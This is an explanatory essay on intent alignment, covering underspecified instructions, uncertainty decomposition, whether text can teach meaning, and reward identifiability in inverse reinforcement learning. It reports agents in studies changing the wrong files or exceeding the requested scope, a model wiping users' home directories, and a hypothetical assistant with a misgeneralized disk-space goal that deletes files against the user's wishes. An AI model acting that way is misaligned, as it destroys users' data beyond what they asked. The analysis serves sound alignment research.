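# Irreducible uncertainty from underspecified instructions and what it implies for intent alignment

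## Intent alignment and instructions with more than one meaning

An AI system is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its principal, the person or group it acts for, wants it to do. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this definition in 2018 and restated it on the podcast AXRP (2021), where the stock example of a failure was a system that wants a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

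Ordinary requests to AI systems can have more than one meaning. A user who tells an assistant to "clear out my old project files" may want it to archive or delete them, since people use the phrase both ways. If the assistant archives the files by mistake, the user has to ask again, but if it deletes them by mistake, the user may lose years of work. Assuming the user had a definite intention, the assistant could not determine it from the words alone.

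This situation is common for coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs commands on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for one such model, warns that a simple instruction such as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 kinds of maintenance job, many of them clean-ups and deletions. Only one version for each job was fully explicit, but the computer environment and the correct action were the same for all 32. Across five pairings of agent and model, the agent changed the wrong object or acted more broadly than the job needed in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it did something. Nearly all the instructions left something unstated, and the researchers had switched off the prompts that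 ask a human for confirmation, so these rates don't measure how often agents go wrong in daily use.

### Ambiguity and missing information

An instruction is underspecified when, given the available context, it fits two or more intentions that call for different actions. If the folder of old project files is empty, the instruction to "clear out" the folder is not underspecified, because every possible meaning calls for the same action.

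Ambiguity differs from underspecification, though people often use the words interchangeably. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, treat ambiguity as a feature of language itself, where a word or sentence has several meanings. Underspecification depends on both the words and the context. Suppose a user asks an assistant to "clear out" old project files, having mentioned an hour earlier that the company's lawyers want every file kept for seven years. "Clear out" is still ambiguous, but the instruction is no longer underspecified because the earlier message makes clear what the assistant should do.

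An instruction with only one meaning can also leave the user's intent unclear. For example, an assistant told to "Permanently delete my old project files" may find files from 2019 and last March and be unable to tell which ones count as old. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of someone asking when the first Harry Potter film came out. No word in the question has a second meaning, but the answer depends on the country, which the person didn't specify.

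*AM-Bench* (2026) tested agents on incomplete instructions and found that leaving out a piece of information lowered the success rate more than wording it ambiguously did. The effect also depended on which piece was unclear. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate was 57.2 percentage points lower than with full instructions, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When a constraint was unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraint fell by 73 points. An unclear constraint is worse for the user because the job looks finished. For example, an agent told to "clear out the old files, but keep anything a client might ask for" could easily delete the old files without making the exception.

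An agent can also be unsure for reasons unrelated to its principal. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has agents report one number for confidence in the next action and another for uncertainty about the request, where earlier methods used a single number. An agent told to "find me a shirt" may be unsure because the shop lists many similar shirts, in which case it should look harder. It may also be unsure because the user gave no size, which it can't find by searching the shop.

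### What "irreducible" means

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two parts. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), an introduction to the subject, gives the standard account, in which epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness and cannot. A forecaster who is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50% faces aleatoric uncertainty about whether it will rain. One whose best guess is 20%, based on very little data, has epistemic uncertainty about that figure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra training data would allow a better prediction than 50% heads.

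But someone who knew the full physical state of the coin in mid-air could predict the result better than chance, as Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. The uncertainty about the same toss therefore depends on which measurements are available.

The same difficulty is sharper in conversation. If an assistant has only the instruction "clear out my old project files", even a perfect model of the language could not tell which meaning the user intends, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. Yet the assistant can ask, and a one-word answer would remove the uncertainty, so it also looks epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues find both descriptions equally defensible. They draw on earlier work in engineering by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the label depends on which uncertainties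 the modeller chooses to try to reduce. On that view, the uncertainty is epistemic as long as the assistant has a question it intends to ask, and aleatoric otherwise.

Researchers disagree about how much epistemic uncertainty there is even in this simple case. Suppose the assistant has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses: the user certainly means "archive", or the user certainly means "delete". Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how strongly the remaining hypotheses conflict, which puts it at its maximum here. Others measure it by how many hypotheses remain, which puts it close to zero because only two are left.

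*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) contains the same confusion. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible noise or ambiguity in the task, and gives an underspecified user instruction as an example. It then recommends asking for clarification, which is fine as practical advice but would reduce the uncertainty. The word "irreducible" therefore makes sense here only if it means "irreducible without asking".

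There are several ways out. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep the two terms for some purposes, such as choosing which examples to collect next when training a model, provided that researchers state what they mean by them. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) is more drastic. Its argument is that researchers should drop the split as their main framework and start from a particular decision and the loss that follows from getting it wrong. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keep the word "epistemic" but tie it to the experiments that someone can actually run. If $x$ is the request, $Y$ the response and $C$ some further piece of context, such as the user's clarification, then the uncertainty that $C$ can be expected to remove is

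$$I(Y;C\mid x)=H(Y\mid x)-\mathbb{E}_{C}\big[H(Y\mid x,C)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over the options and is zero when one option is certain. The formula defines irreducible uncertainty only relative to a particular $C$, so we must specify $C$ before we can compute it.

This last approach suits instructions best, because an assistant has different sources to turn to. It treats uncertainty as irreducible when more data of the same kind cannot remove it, though another kind may. One kind is static data, a fixed body of text, behaviour or ratings collected without the learner choosing what to ask. Another is answers to queries, which are questions or test choices that the system selects and puts to its principal. With more records of what other people meant by "clear out", the assistant can estimate more exactly how many of them wanted deletion.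 But if nothing in those records distinguishes this user from the rest, the assistant cannot learn from them which group this user belongs to. Kirchhof and colleagues similarly write that underspecification cannot be "trained away" with more knowledge, since it arises when the user speaks.

Asking the user a follow-up question does not always help. The user may not know the missing fact either, and some questions have several right answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to name one princess from the film *Frozen*, where both Elsa and Anna are correct. The user has no hidden intention in such a case for a follow-up question to uncover.

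The technical term for what a kind of data can settle is identifiability. A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one possible value for it. Take two unknown numbers, $a$ and $b$:

- Every observation is of the sum, $a+b=10$. A million of them still fit 7 and 3, or 6 and 4.
- Add one observation of the difference, $a-b=4$. Only 7 and 3 remain.

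The two numbers are identifiable from a sum and a difference, but not from sums alone. If both were known to be positive whole numbers, the sum alone would leave nine possible pairs. This is called partial identifiability, where the data rule out some candidates but leave more than one.

Tomov and colleagues prove a result of this type about language models. Suppose a model gives "archive" and "delete" a probability of one half each. The true answers may also divide evenly, leaving the model nothing to learn, or one answer may be certain and the model has not learned it. Tomov and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the mismatch between the true distribution and the predicted one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), which is zero in the even case and $\log 2$ in the certain one. Because the prediction is the same in both, no formula that uses only the prediction can distinguish the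 two cases. The result does not rule out distinguishing them with other evidence, such as the true distribution of answers.

### Not knowing the user's goal, and not knowing the system's

The uncertainty discussed so far is the assistant's uncertainty about its user. Developers may also be uncertain about what goal their training has given the assistant.

A policy is a rule saying what an agent does in each situation. A reward function describes what an agent wants by assigning a number to each situation or action. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on thousands of tidying jobs, and in every one the user happened to want the files permanently deleted. One possible reward function puts a high value on the user getting what they want, and another puts a high value on free disk space. Deletion scores highest under both in every training job, so an assistant with either goal would have followed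 the same policy and earned the same praise. The training data therefore do not determine which goal the assistant ends up with, and the difference appears only later, when a user wants the files archived.

Different people have to close these two gaps, by different means, even though in both cases some body of data fits more than one goal and the same mathematics often applies. An assistant that does not know what its user means can ask. Asking does not help with an assistant that values disk space, because it may understand that the user wants an archive and still delete the files. Its developer has to observe what it does in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions.

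Christiano's definition separates the two. It concerns what the system is trying to do, and Christiano meant "what its principal wants" as a description of that aim, whatever the principal turns out to want. On this reading, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its principal likes them is aligned even if the principal prefers oranges. Likewise, an assistant that weighs the evidence, concludes that "clear out" probably means "delete", and is wrong has made a mistake about its principal but has not failed at intent alignment. The assistant that values disk space has failed at it, even when it deletes files that the user wanted deleted.

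A model can lose files in a third way, by making an error in execution. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6, running with full access to a computer and no sandbox, wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases after mishandling a variable intended to point to a temporary folder. OpenAI called it "an honest mistake". If that account is right, the model interpreted its users' instructions roughly correctly but got the command wrong. Someone looking only at the empty directory could not have told whether the cause was an execution error, a misread instruction or a bad goal.

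Many researchers and companies use "misalignment" more broadly than Christiano does. She et al. apply it to any action that rests on an unjustified reading of the request, even without a bad motive. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 counts going beyond the user's intent as misaligned behaviour, and reports that the model does so more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. The broad usage is natural for a user who has just lost a folder, but the narrow one is more useful for predicting what the assistant will do next. An assistant that guessed wrong should guess better when given more information, while one whose goal is to free disk space will use the same information to free more of it.

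It is not always easy to tell whether an assistant made a mistake or was not trying to do what the principal wants. Suppose an assistant rates the two meanings of "clear out" as equally likely, knows that deletion is permanent, knows that the user could answer a question in five seconds, and deletes the files without asking. No one could have made a better guess about the meaning. But deciding whether to ask is part of trying to do what the principal wants, and nearly any user would rather answer a short question than lose the files. The assistant may have badly overestimated how much this user dislikes interruptions, in which case it was still only mistaken, or it may not have cared. A developer could not tell which from the deletion alone and would have to see how the assistant behaves when the stakes and the burden of asking change.

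## Why more training text may not show what a particular user means

A language model learns mainly by predicting text. Training adjusts the probability it gives each possible next word to match how often that word follows in the data. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, give the example of "the cat sat on the", which could reasonably continue with "mat", "floor" or "couch". An ideal model would spread its probability over these words in proportion to how often each one follows the phrase.

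Suppose the training text includes millions of conversations in which someone tells an assistant to "clear out my old project files", and each continues long enough to show what the person meant (many real conversations don't). If 70% of these people wanted the files archived and 30% wanted them deleted, an ideal model learns those proportions. When a new user types the same sentence, the model assigns a 70% probability to archiving and 30% to deleting, and more conversations of the same kind will not change these probabilities.

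### The error that unlimited text leaves

With a hundred such conversations, an estimate of the 70% share would typically be off by four or five percentage points. With a million, it would be off by about a twentieth of a point. But the assistant still has to do something with this user's files. If it archives with probability $q$ and otherwise deletes, its chance of being wrong is

$$0.3\,q+0.7\,(1-q)=0.7-0.4\,q,$$

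which is lowest when $q=1$. The best policy is therefore to archive every time, and it is wrong for 30% of users. An assistant that chose at random in proportion to the odds, as a language model does when it samples its answers, would be wrong 42% of the time. These figures treat the two mistakes as equally bad and assume that the assistant cannot simply ask.

The uncertainty that remains, measured by entropy, is

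$$H=-0.7\log_2 0.7-0.3\log_2 0.3\approx 0.88\text{ bits},$$

where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An assistant that had seen no conversations at all and rated the two meanings as equally likely would start with one bit. Millions of conversations have removed 0.12 bits of its uncertainty about this user.

Kirchhof and colleagues give a formula that shows which part of the problem training can improve. If $x$ is the request, $t$ the task the user has in mind and $y$ the response, then

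$$P(y\mid x)=\int P(y\mid t)\,P(t\mid x)\,dt.$$

With two possible tasks, the probability of a response is 0.7 times its probability given "archive" plus 0.3 times its probability given "delete". Training can improve $P(y\mid t)$, for example by teaching the model which command archives a folder. It can also bring $P(t\mid x)$ closer to the true 70/30 split, but it cannot move $P(t\mid x)$ towards what this particular user wants.

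A model cannot observe the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) represents each writer by a belief state $w$, which affects how likely the writer is to produce a text $z$. Since $w$ is missing from the data, even a perfect model learns only the average over writers, $p(z)=\mathbb{E}_{w}[p(z\mid w)]$. In the paper's example, a line about swinging swords is much more likely to come from a Viking hero than from someone reviewing a coffee maker, but the model's probability for that line averages over both.

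Real models fall short of the ideal. Zucchet and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that a context with $k$ equally likely continuations uses roughly $k$ times as much of a network's capacity as a context with only one, and that the network learns it more slowly. By their measure of ambiguity, a 70/30 split counts as about 1.8 options, so it should be only somewhat harder to learn than a certain outcome. Small errors in the estimated odds also have little effect on the guess. A model that estimates the split as 60/40 will still archive and be wrong 30% of the time, although its estimate of how much it needs to ask may be off.

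### How context lowers the floor

The 30% floor applies only to an assistant that sees nothing except the instruction. Suppose the assistant can also see how full the user's disk is, and that 95% of the half of users with plenty of room mean "archive", compared with 45% of the half with almost none.

| What the assistant sees | Users who mean "archive" | Best guess | Wrong | Bits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
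| Instruction only | 70% | archive | 30% | 0.88 |
| Instruction and a disk with room | 95% | archive | 5% | 0.29 |
| Instruction and a nearly full disk | 45% | delete | 45% | 0.99 |
| Average over both kinds of disk | 70% | | 25% | 0.64 |

The error falls from 30% to 25%, and all of the improvement comes from users with full disks. For them the assistant switches from archiving, which would be wrong 55% of the time, to deleting, which is wrong 45% of the time. Yet it is less sure about these users than it was before it looked at the disk. Almost nobody would want files deleted on those odds, which is a good reason not to rely on error rates alone when one of the mistakes is permanent.

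A cue can be informative without lowering the error. If the two shares had been 85% and 55%, the best guess would have been "archive" for everyone and the error would have stayed at 30%, even though the uncertainty would have fallen to 0.80 bits. In general, the lowest possible error given a cue $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[1-\max_{m}P(m\mid c)\big],$$

where $m$ ranges over the possible meanings. An extra cue never raises this figure, because an ideal assistant is free to ignore it.

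More training text does help here, because the model has to learn what a full disk suggests about its owner. A poorly trained model may be wrong 30% of the time, even though the answer is partly visible on the screen. More training can reduce that to 25%, but going lower requires another cue, such as the user's earlier messages. With enough context, the lowest achievable error rate can drop almost to zero, for example when the user has just mentioned the lawyers who want every file kept.

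But short requests with little context are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite Min and colleagues, who found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries. A search engine would not necessarily be wrong about half of its users, because many ambiguous questions have one reading that nearly everyone intends, and the search engine usually knows at least which country the user is in.

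### Whether text can teach meaning at all

The argument so far has assumed that the model understands English perfectly. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a model could not learn even that from text alone. They distinguish form, the marks, sounds or bytes of language, from meaning, the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Conventional meaning is the part that stays constant wherever people use an expression. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", that person starts from the conventional meaning and uses the situation to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat. A language model in training sees only forms. Since the data contain neither the speakers' intentions nor the things they were talking about, Bender and Koller conclude that the model cannot learn how words relate to either, however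 much text it is trained on.

Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands, where two stranded English speakers are sending each other messages. The octopus has never seen land, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only reply with praise that followed similar messages in the past, because it has no idea what rope or a coconut is. When the islander is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and now has to run a program. They think it clearly could not, because nothing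 in the code specifies how to execute it.

The octopus has a different problem from the assistant with the project files. Any English speaker who had lived on land could take the octopus's place and give some advice about the bear, but that person, in the assistant's place, could not tell from one sentence whether a stranger wants the files archived or deleted.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the Java example. It starts from an objection that Bender and Koller had partly conceded, that real code contains tests. A programmer who sets `x` to 3 and then writes `assert x == 3` expects the test to pass, so a reader who does not know the language can learn from it what setting a variable does. In the paper's mathematical model, an assertion tells the learner whether two expressions have the same value in a given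 context. The learner can request any assertion and always gets a true answer, which is far more than static text would offer. From these answers, it must build a representation of each expression that shows which expressions are equal in each context.

A learner can work out which expressions are equal when every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as in simple arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position in the list as a label. Then "2+6" and "4+4" get the same label, and "2+7" gets another. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself. The learner still doesn't find out how these values relate to the world, for example that an octopus has 8 arms.

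The method breaks down when an expression's value can depend on its context, as with variables in code and pronouns in English. To show that no other method would work, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small Python programs. Each program checks whether a visible number $n$ is less than a hidden number $M$, which is the same throughout a language and may be infinite. The learner has to represent this check well enough to tell, for every $n$, whether $n$ is less than $M$.

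Suppose that $M$ is infinite. Every assertion the learner requests then shows that the check comes out true. The learner has to stop at some point, and the largest $n$ it has tried may be 1,000. But it would have received the same answers if $M$ were 1,001, in which case the check comes out false for $n=1{,}001$ and everything above. The learner's representation is therefore wrong for one of the two languages. The same argument applies to any procedure that eventually stops, so no computer program can recover the meaning for every language in the family. In this sense, recovering the meaning is uncomputable.

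The theorem is weaker than it may sound. An endless list of assertions would fix $M$, because each value of $M$ makes a different set of them true. $M is therefore identifiable, but the learner never knows when it has seen enough. The 70/30 floor is a harder limit, since even an endless list of conversations would not remove it. Merrill and colleagues also point out that a ceiling on $n$ makes the problem easy. With a ceiling of one million, the learner could find $M$ to the precision it needs with about 20 well-chosen assertions. Their definition also allows no mistakes, so a learner that is wrong only on enormous numbers fails in the same way as one that has learned nothing.

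They do not claim to have proved anything about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder than code. They add that the hidden values could stand for speakers' intentions. In that case, even a learner that could request true assertions about what people intended would fail on some languages.

### What people put into their text

Both arguments must account for the fact that people often explain what they mean in writing. They define words and correct misunderstandings, and the training data surely includes a message like "sorry, by 'clear out' I meant archive". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove that some meaning can be recovered even from text without such explanations, provided that writers behave in certain ways. Their proof concerns entailment, where one sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is.

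In the simplest case, writers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then a sentence $x$ entails a sentence $y$ exactly when

$$p(xy)=p(xx),$$

which means that a writer who has just written $x$ is as likely to go on to $y$ as to repeat $x$. Take "I have two cats" and "I have a cat". Anyone who believes the first also believes the second, so the second is always available as a next sentence. "I have a dog" is available only to some of these writers, and therefore turns up less often. A second theorem gives a similar equation for more realistic writers, who try to be informative and brief. Counting sentences to apply it would take about $10^{10}$ sentences if each sentence has four words, which is roughly the training data of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. For ten-word sentences it would take about ten million times as many.

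*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the second equation on probabilities from real language models. The equation detected entailment well above chance, but on the broad datasets only with its direction reversed. The theory predicted that people would avoid sentences that add nothing to what they have already written, but people do repeat themselves, often to explain something. In samples from six kinds of text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five sentences before them, whereas the theory would have allowed about 0.001%. So text contains information about meaning, but a reader can extract it only with roughly correct assumptions about why people write what they do.

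Knowledge of convention and purpose also settles many cases that the words leave open. In "I moved the folder off the disk because it was full", "it" is the disk, but if "full" is changed to "important", "it" is the folder. Researchers once used such sentences, called Winograd schemas, to test understanding, because resolving the pronoun seemed to take common sense. By December 2021, as Quanta Magazine reported, language models resolved about 97% of one standard set, roughly as well as people do. But the test includes only sentences on which people agree. If the sentence ended "because it was old", neither a reader nor a model could tell whether the folder or the disk was old.

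A more philosophical reply is that meaning doesn't depend on contact with objects. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp could be microscopic or larger than a house and still be a stamp, as long as it had the right connection to payment, letters and delivery. Text reflects such relations because human thought produced it, much as the moon's movements reflect gravity. On this view, the octopus may know a lot about coconuts without knowing what they look like. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also cites Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that words can refer to things through a community's history of using them. People talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having had any contact with it, and a model that learned from their writing may be able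 to refer to it too.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the representations in a text-only model are meaningless if meaning is reference alone, but can have meaning if meaning also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents its object. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, around half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial way.

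For the user with the project files, it makes little difference who is right. Even if Piantadosi and Hill are right, and a model has learned from text everything about how archiving relates to deleting, including how often people regret deleting, it still hasn't learned which one this user means today. Piantadosi and Hill themselves say that the models of 2022 lacked knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's words.

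### What the models of 2026 refute

When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" An assistant in 2026 would give usable advice about the bear and could probably improve the catapult. It can also work out what a Java program does, often without running it. Systems built on text prediction have therefore gone beyond small talk, contrary to one reading of the octopus thought experiment.

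The argument in principle is harder to refute this way because it covers only systems that learn from text prediction alone. Today's assistants have usually also learned from images, human ratings and the results of running code. Bender and Koller said in 2020 that their argument did not apply to training data that goes beyond form. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) makes the same point and adds that the argument therefore justifies no strong prediction about models trained on such data. This limit also means that the argument now supports few conclusions about the systems people use.

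Evidence from text-only models is more relevant. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that a simple linear transformation can map language models' representations of words onto separate vision models' representations of pictures, accurately enough to retrieve the right visual concept. If text carried no information about what things look like, the two sets of representations should not line up. A defender of the octopus argument could answer that any matched pairs of words and pictures used to find the transformation already connect language to the world. Even so, a few pairs would account for very little of the match between the two sets.

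Bender and Koller also said it would seem to contradict their principle if a model translated accurately between languages after seeing text in each but no translations. They added that one could instead conclude that translation does not require understanding. That makes it hard to say what a text-only model could do that would count against the principle.

None of these abilities changes the 70/30 calculation, which already assumed perfect understanding. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An image generator may be able to draw an oak table and a pine table equally well. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the type of table probably matters more than the food, but the request mentions neither the catalogue nor the wood. Greater skill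 at drawing does not supply the missing detail. Current systems also do not reliably notice when details are missing. The research agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) mostly answered incomplete queries without recognising the gap.

However much text it is trained on, an assistant cannot distinguish between two users whose instructions, earlier messages and files are identical, even if one wants the files archived and the other wants them deleted. Because it sees the same information in both cases, it can treat the two users differently only by chance, and if it always archives, it will always be wrong about one of them. This holds for any model, and for a human assistant too. How much it matters depends on how often people who look the same to the assistant want different things, which may be rare when the assistant has years of a user's correspondence and common when it has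 one sentence. More text can still help indirectly. Kirchhof and colleagues grant that a model could learn which questions to ask from records of conversations, such as those in customer service, where employees ask much the same things every day, but those records do not contain this particular user's answers.

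## What watching an optimal agent reveals about its goals

An assistant that cannot learn a user's wishes from text may still learn something about them by watching what the user does. Someone who deletes their old project files whenever they pile up has revealed a preference, even without explaining it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Economists have long studied much the same problem under another name, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also describe what they believe is the largest published application. Researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

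The basic theory assumes that the agent always acts optimally, and that the observer knows how the environment works and sees what the agent would do in every situation. Even then, the observer usually cannot identify the agent's reward function.

### Which rewards fit the behaviour

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, which has four parts besides the reward function:

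- The states are the situations the agent can be in.
- The actions are what it can do in each state.
- The transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ give the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. A reward $t$ steps away has $\gamma^t$ times its full weight.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in 2000 which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In the notation of Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

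$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

$R$ lists the reward of each state. Each row of the matrix $P_\pi$ gives the chances of reaching each state next if the agent follows its policy, and $P_a$ does the same for an agent that takes action $a$ instead. $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse in the middle equals $I+\gamma P_\pi+\gamma^2P_\pi^2+\dots$, so multiplying it by $R$ gives the total discounted reward the agent will collect from each starting state. The condition therefore holds when no action $a$ leads anywhere better than the policy does.

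Suppose the old project files can be in three states: kept on the disk, archived on another drive, or deleted. Each day the user can leave them alone, archive them or delete them. This computer has no second drive, so archiving fails and the files stay on the disk. Archived and deleted files stay that way permanently. The discount factor is 0.9, and the user deletes the files.

If the files are gone, the user collects $R_{\text{gone}}$ every day from then on, which is worth $10R_{\text{gone}}$ in total because $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. If the files are still there today and the user deletes them, the total is $R_{\text{kept}}+9R_{\text{gone}}$. Ng and Russell's condition requires the first total to be at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

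$$R_{\text{gone}}\ \ge\ R_{\text{kept}}.$$

The behaviour reveals only this inequality. $R_{\text{archived}}$ does not appear in it and so can take any value. If all three rewards lie between 0 and 1, half of the possible combinations satisfy the inequality. Watching the user delete files on this computer for another thousand days would produce the same inequality each time and rule out no further combinations.

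Two very different users satisfy it:

| | Kept | Archived | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who wants disk space | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| A user who wants privacy | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both delete the files because deletion is the only way to get anything they want. The all-zero reward function also fits, since it satisfies Ng and Russell's condition, as $0\ge 0$, for every policy in every environment. A user with that reward function doesn't care what happens to the files and might delete them out of habit.

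Now someone plugs in an external drive, and archiving works. For the user who wants space, archiving leads to a total of 10 and deleting to 6, so this user archives. For the user who wants privacy, the totals are 0 and 10, so this user keeps deleting. An observer who sees a deletion on the new computer is left with one third of the possible combinations, or one sixth if it sees the files archived. But an assistant that had watched only the old computer could not tell which of the two users was now asking it to "clear out my old project files".

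### Harmless and real ambiguity

Amin and Singh separate two reasons why an observer cannot pin down a reward function. One is representational. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes what an agent does in any environment. The user who wants disk space could equally have the rewards 3, 8 and 6, which are the old ones multiplied by 5 with 3 added. This is like quoting prices in cents instead of dollars, so no one needs to resolve it. They rescale every reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.

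They also count the all-zero reward as a representational problem. An agent that doesn't care about anything may behave in any way, including exactly like an agent that does care, so no series of observations can rule it out. In practice, an observer usually has good reason to think that a person who keeps deleting files wants something.

The other reason is experimental. Two reward functions may really differ but produce the same behavior in this environment. The users who want space and privacy are an example. Amin and Singh give another, in which an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square $y$ on the way. By putting up walls, an experimenter can find out that $y$ is rewarding too, and even that the agent prefers $y$ to $x$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4.

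Their simulations show how hard it can be to infer an agent's rewards from its behavior in one environment. On grids of 100 squares, they gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest nothing. They tried many combinations of a single maze and a standard rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the agent's behavior. Even for the best combination, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. But an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs only a few experiments to remove the experimental ambiguity.

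### Potential shaping

A subtler kind of ambiguity concerns when the reward arrives. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a change to the reward function that never affects which policies are optimal. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Then replace the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$ with

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

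Over a whole sequence of moves, the extra terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. The agent gains each later state's potential when it arrives and loses it, with the same discount, when it moves on. Every plan from $s_0$ therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan doesn't change.

Suppose the user of the computer without a second drive likes a tidy disk, so each day without the files is worth 1 point, while the effort of deleting them subtracts 3. The day of the deletion then brings $1-3=-2$ points, and each later day brings 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is $-2+9=7$. Leaving the files alone brings 0, so the user deletes them.

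If $\Phi(\text{gone})=10$ and $\Phi(\text{kept})=0$, the reward on the day of the deletion becomes $-2+0.9\times10-0=7$, and the reward on each later day becomes $1+0.9\times10-10=0$. These rewards describe a user who enjoys the deletion itself and gets nothing from a tidy disk afterwards. The total is again 7, and the two users behave identically as long as the computer and the discount factor stay the same.

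One person wants a result and the other wants to do something that happens to produce it, so their goals are different and this isn't just another change of units.

### Agents that sometimes choose the worse action

A perfect optimizer reveals only which action is best. Real agents sometimes choose worse ones, and how often they do so might show how much they care. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is the entropy of its choices multiplied by a number $\lambda$, and such an agent is called entropy-regularized. It takes each action with probability

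$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing as usual, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. Good actions are common and bad ones are rare, but every action has some chance.

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and the user deletes the files on 90% of the days when they could. Deleting the files is then worth $\log 9$, or about 2.2, more than leaving them alone. An observer would see a perfect optimizer delete the files every time, whether the difference was 2.2 or 2,000.

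But $Q$ mixes today's reward with everything that follows from it, and the choices do not show how to divide the total between them. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy of this kind, and any function $v$ whatsoever, there is exactly one reward function that produces the policy and has $v$ as its value function:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

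With three states and three actions, the reward function consists of nine numbers. The three choice probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only two independent numbers per state, or six in all. This leaves three numbers free, one for each state.

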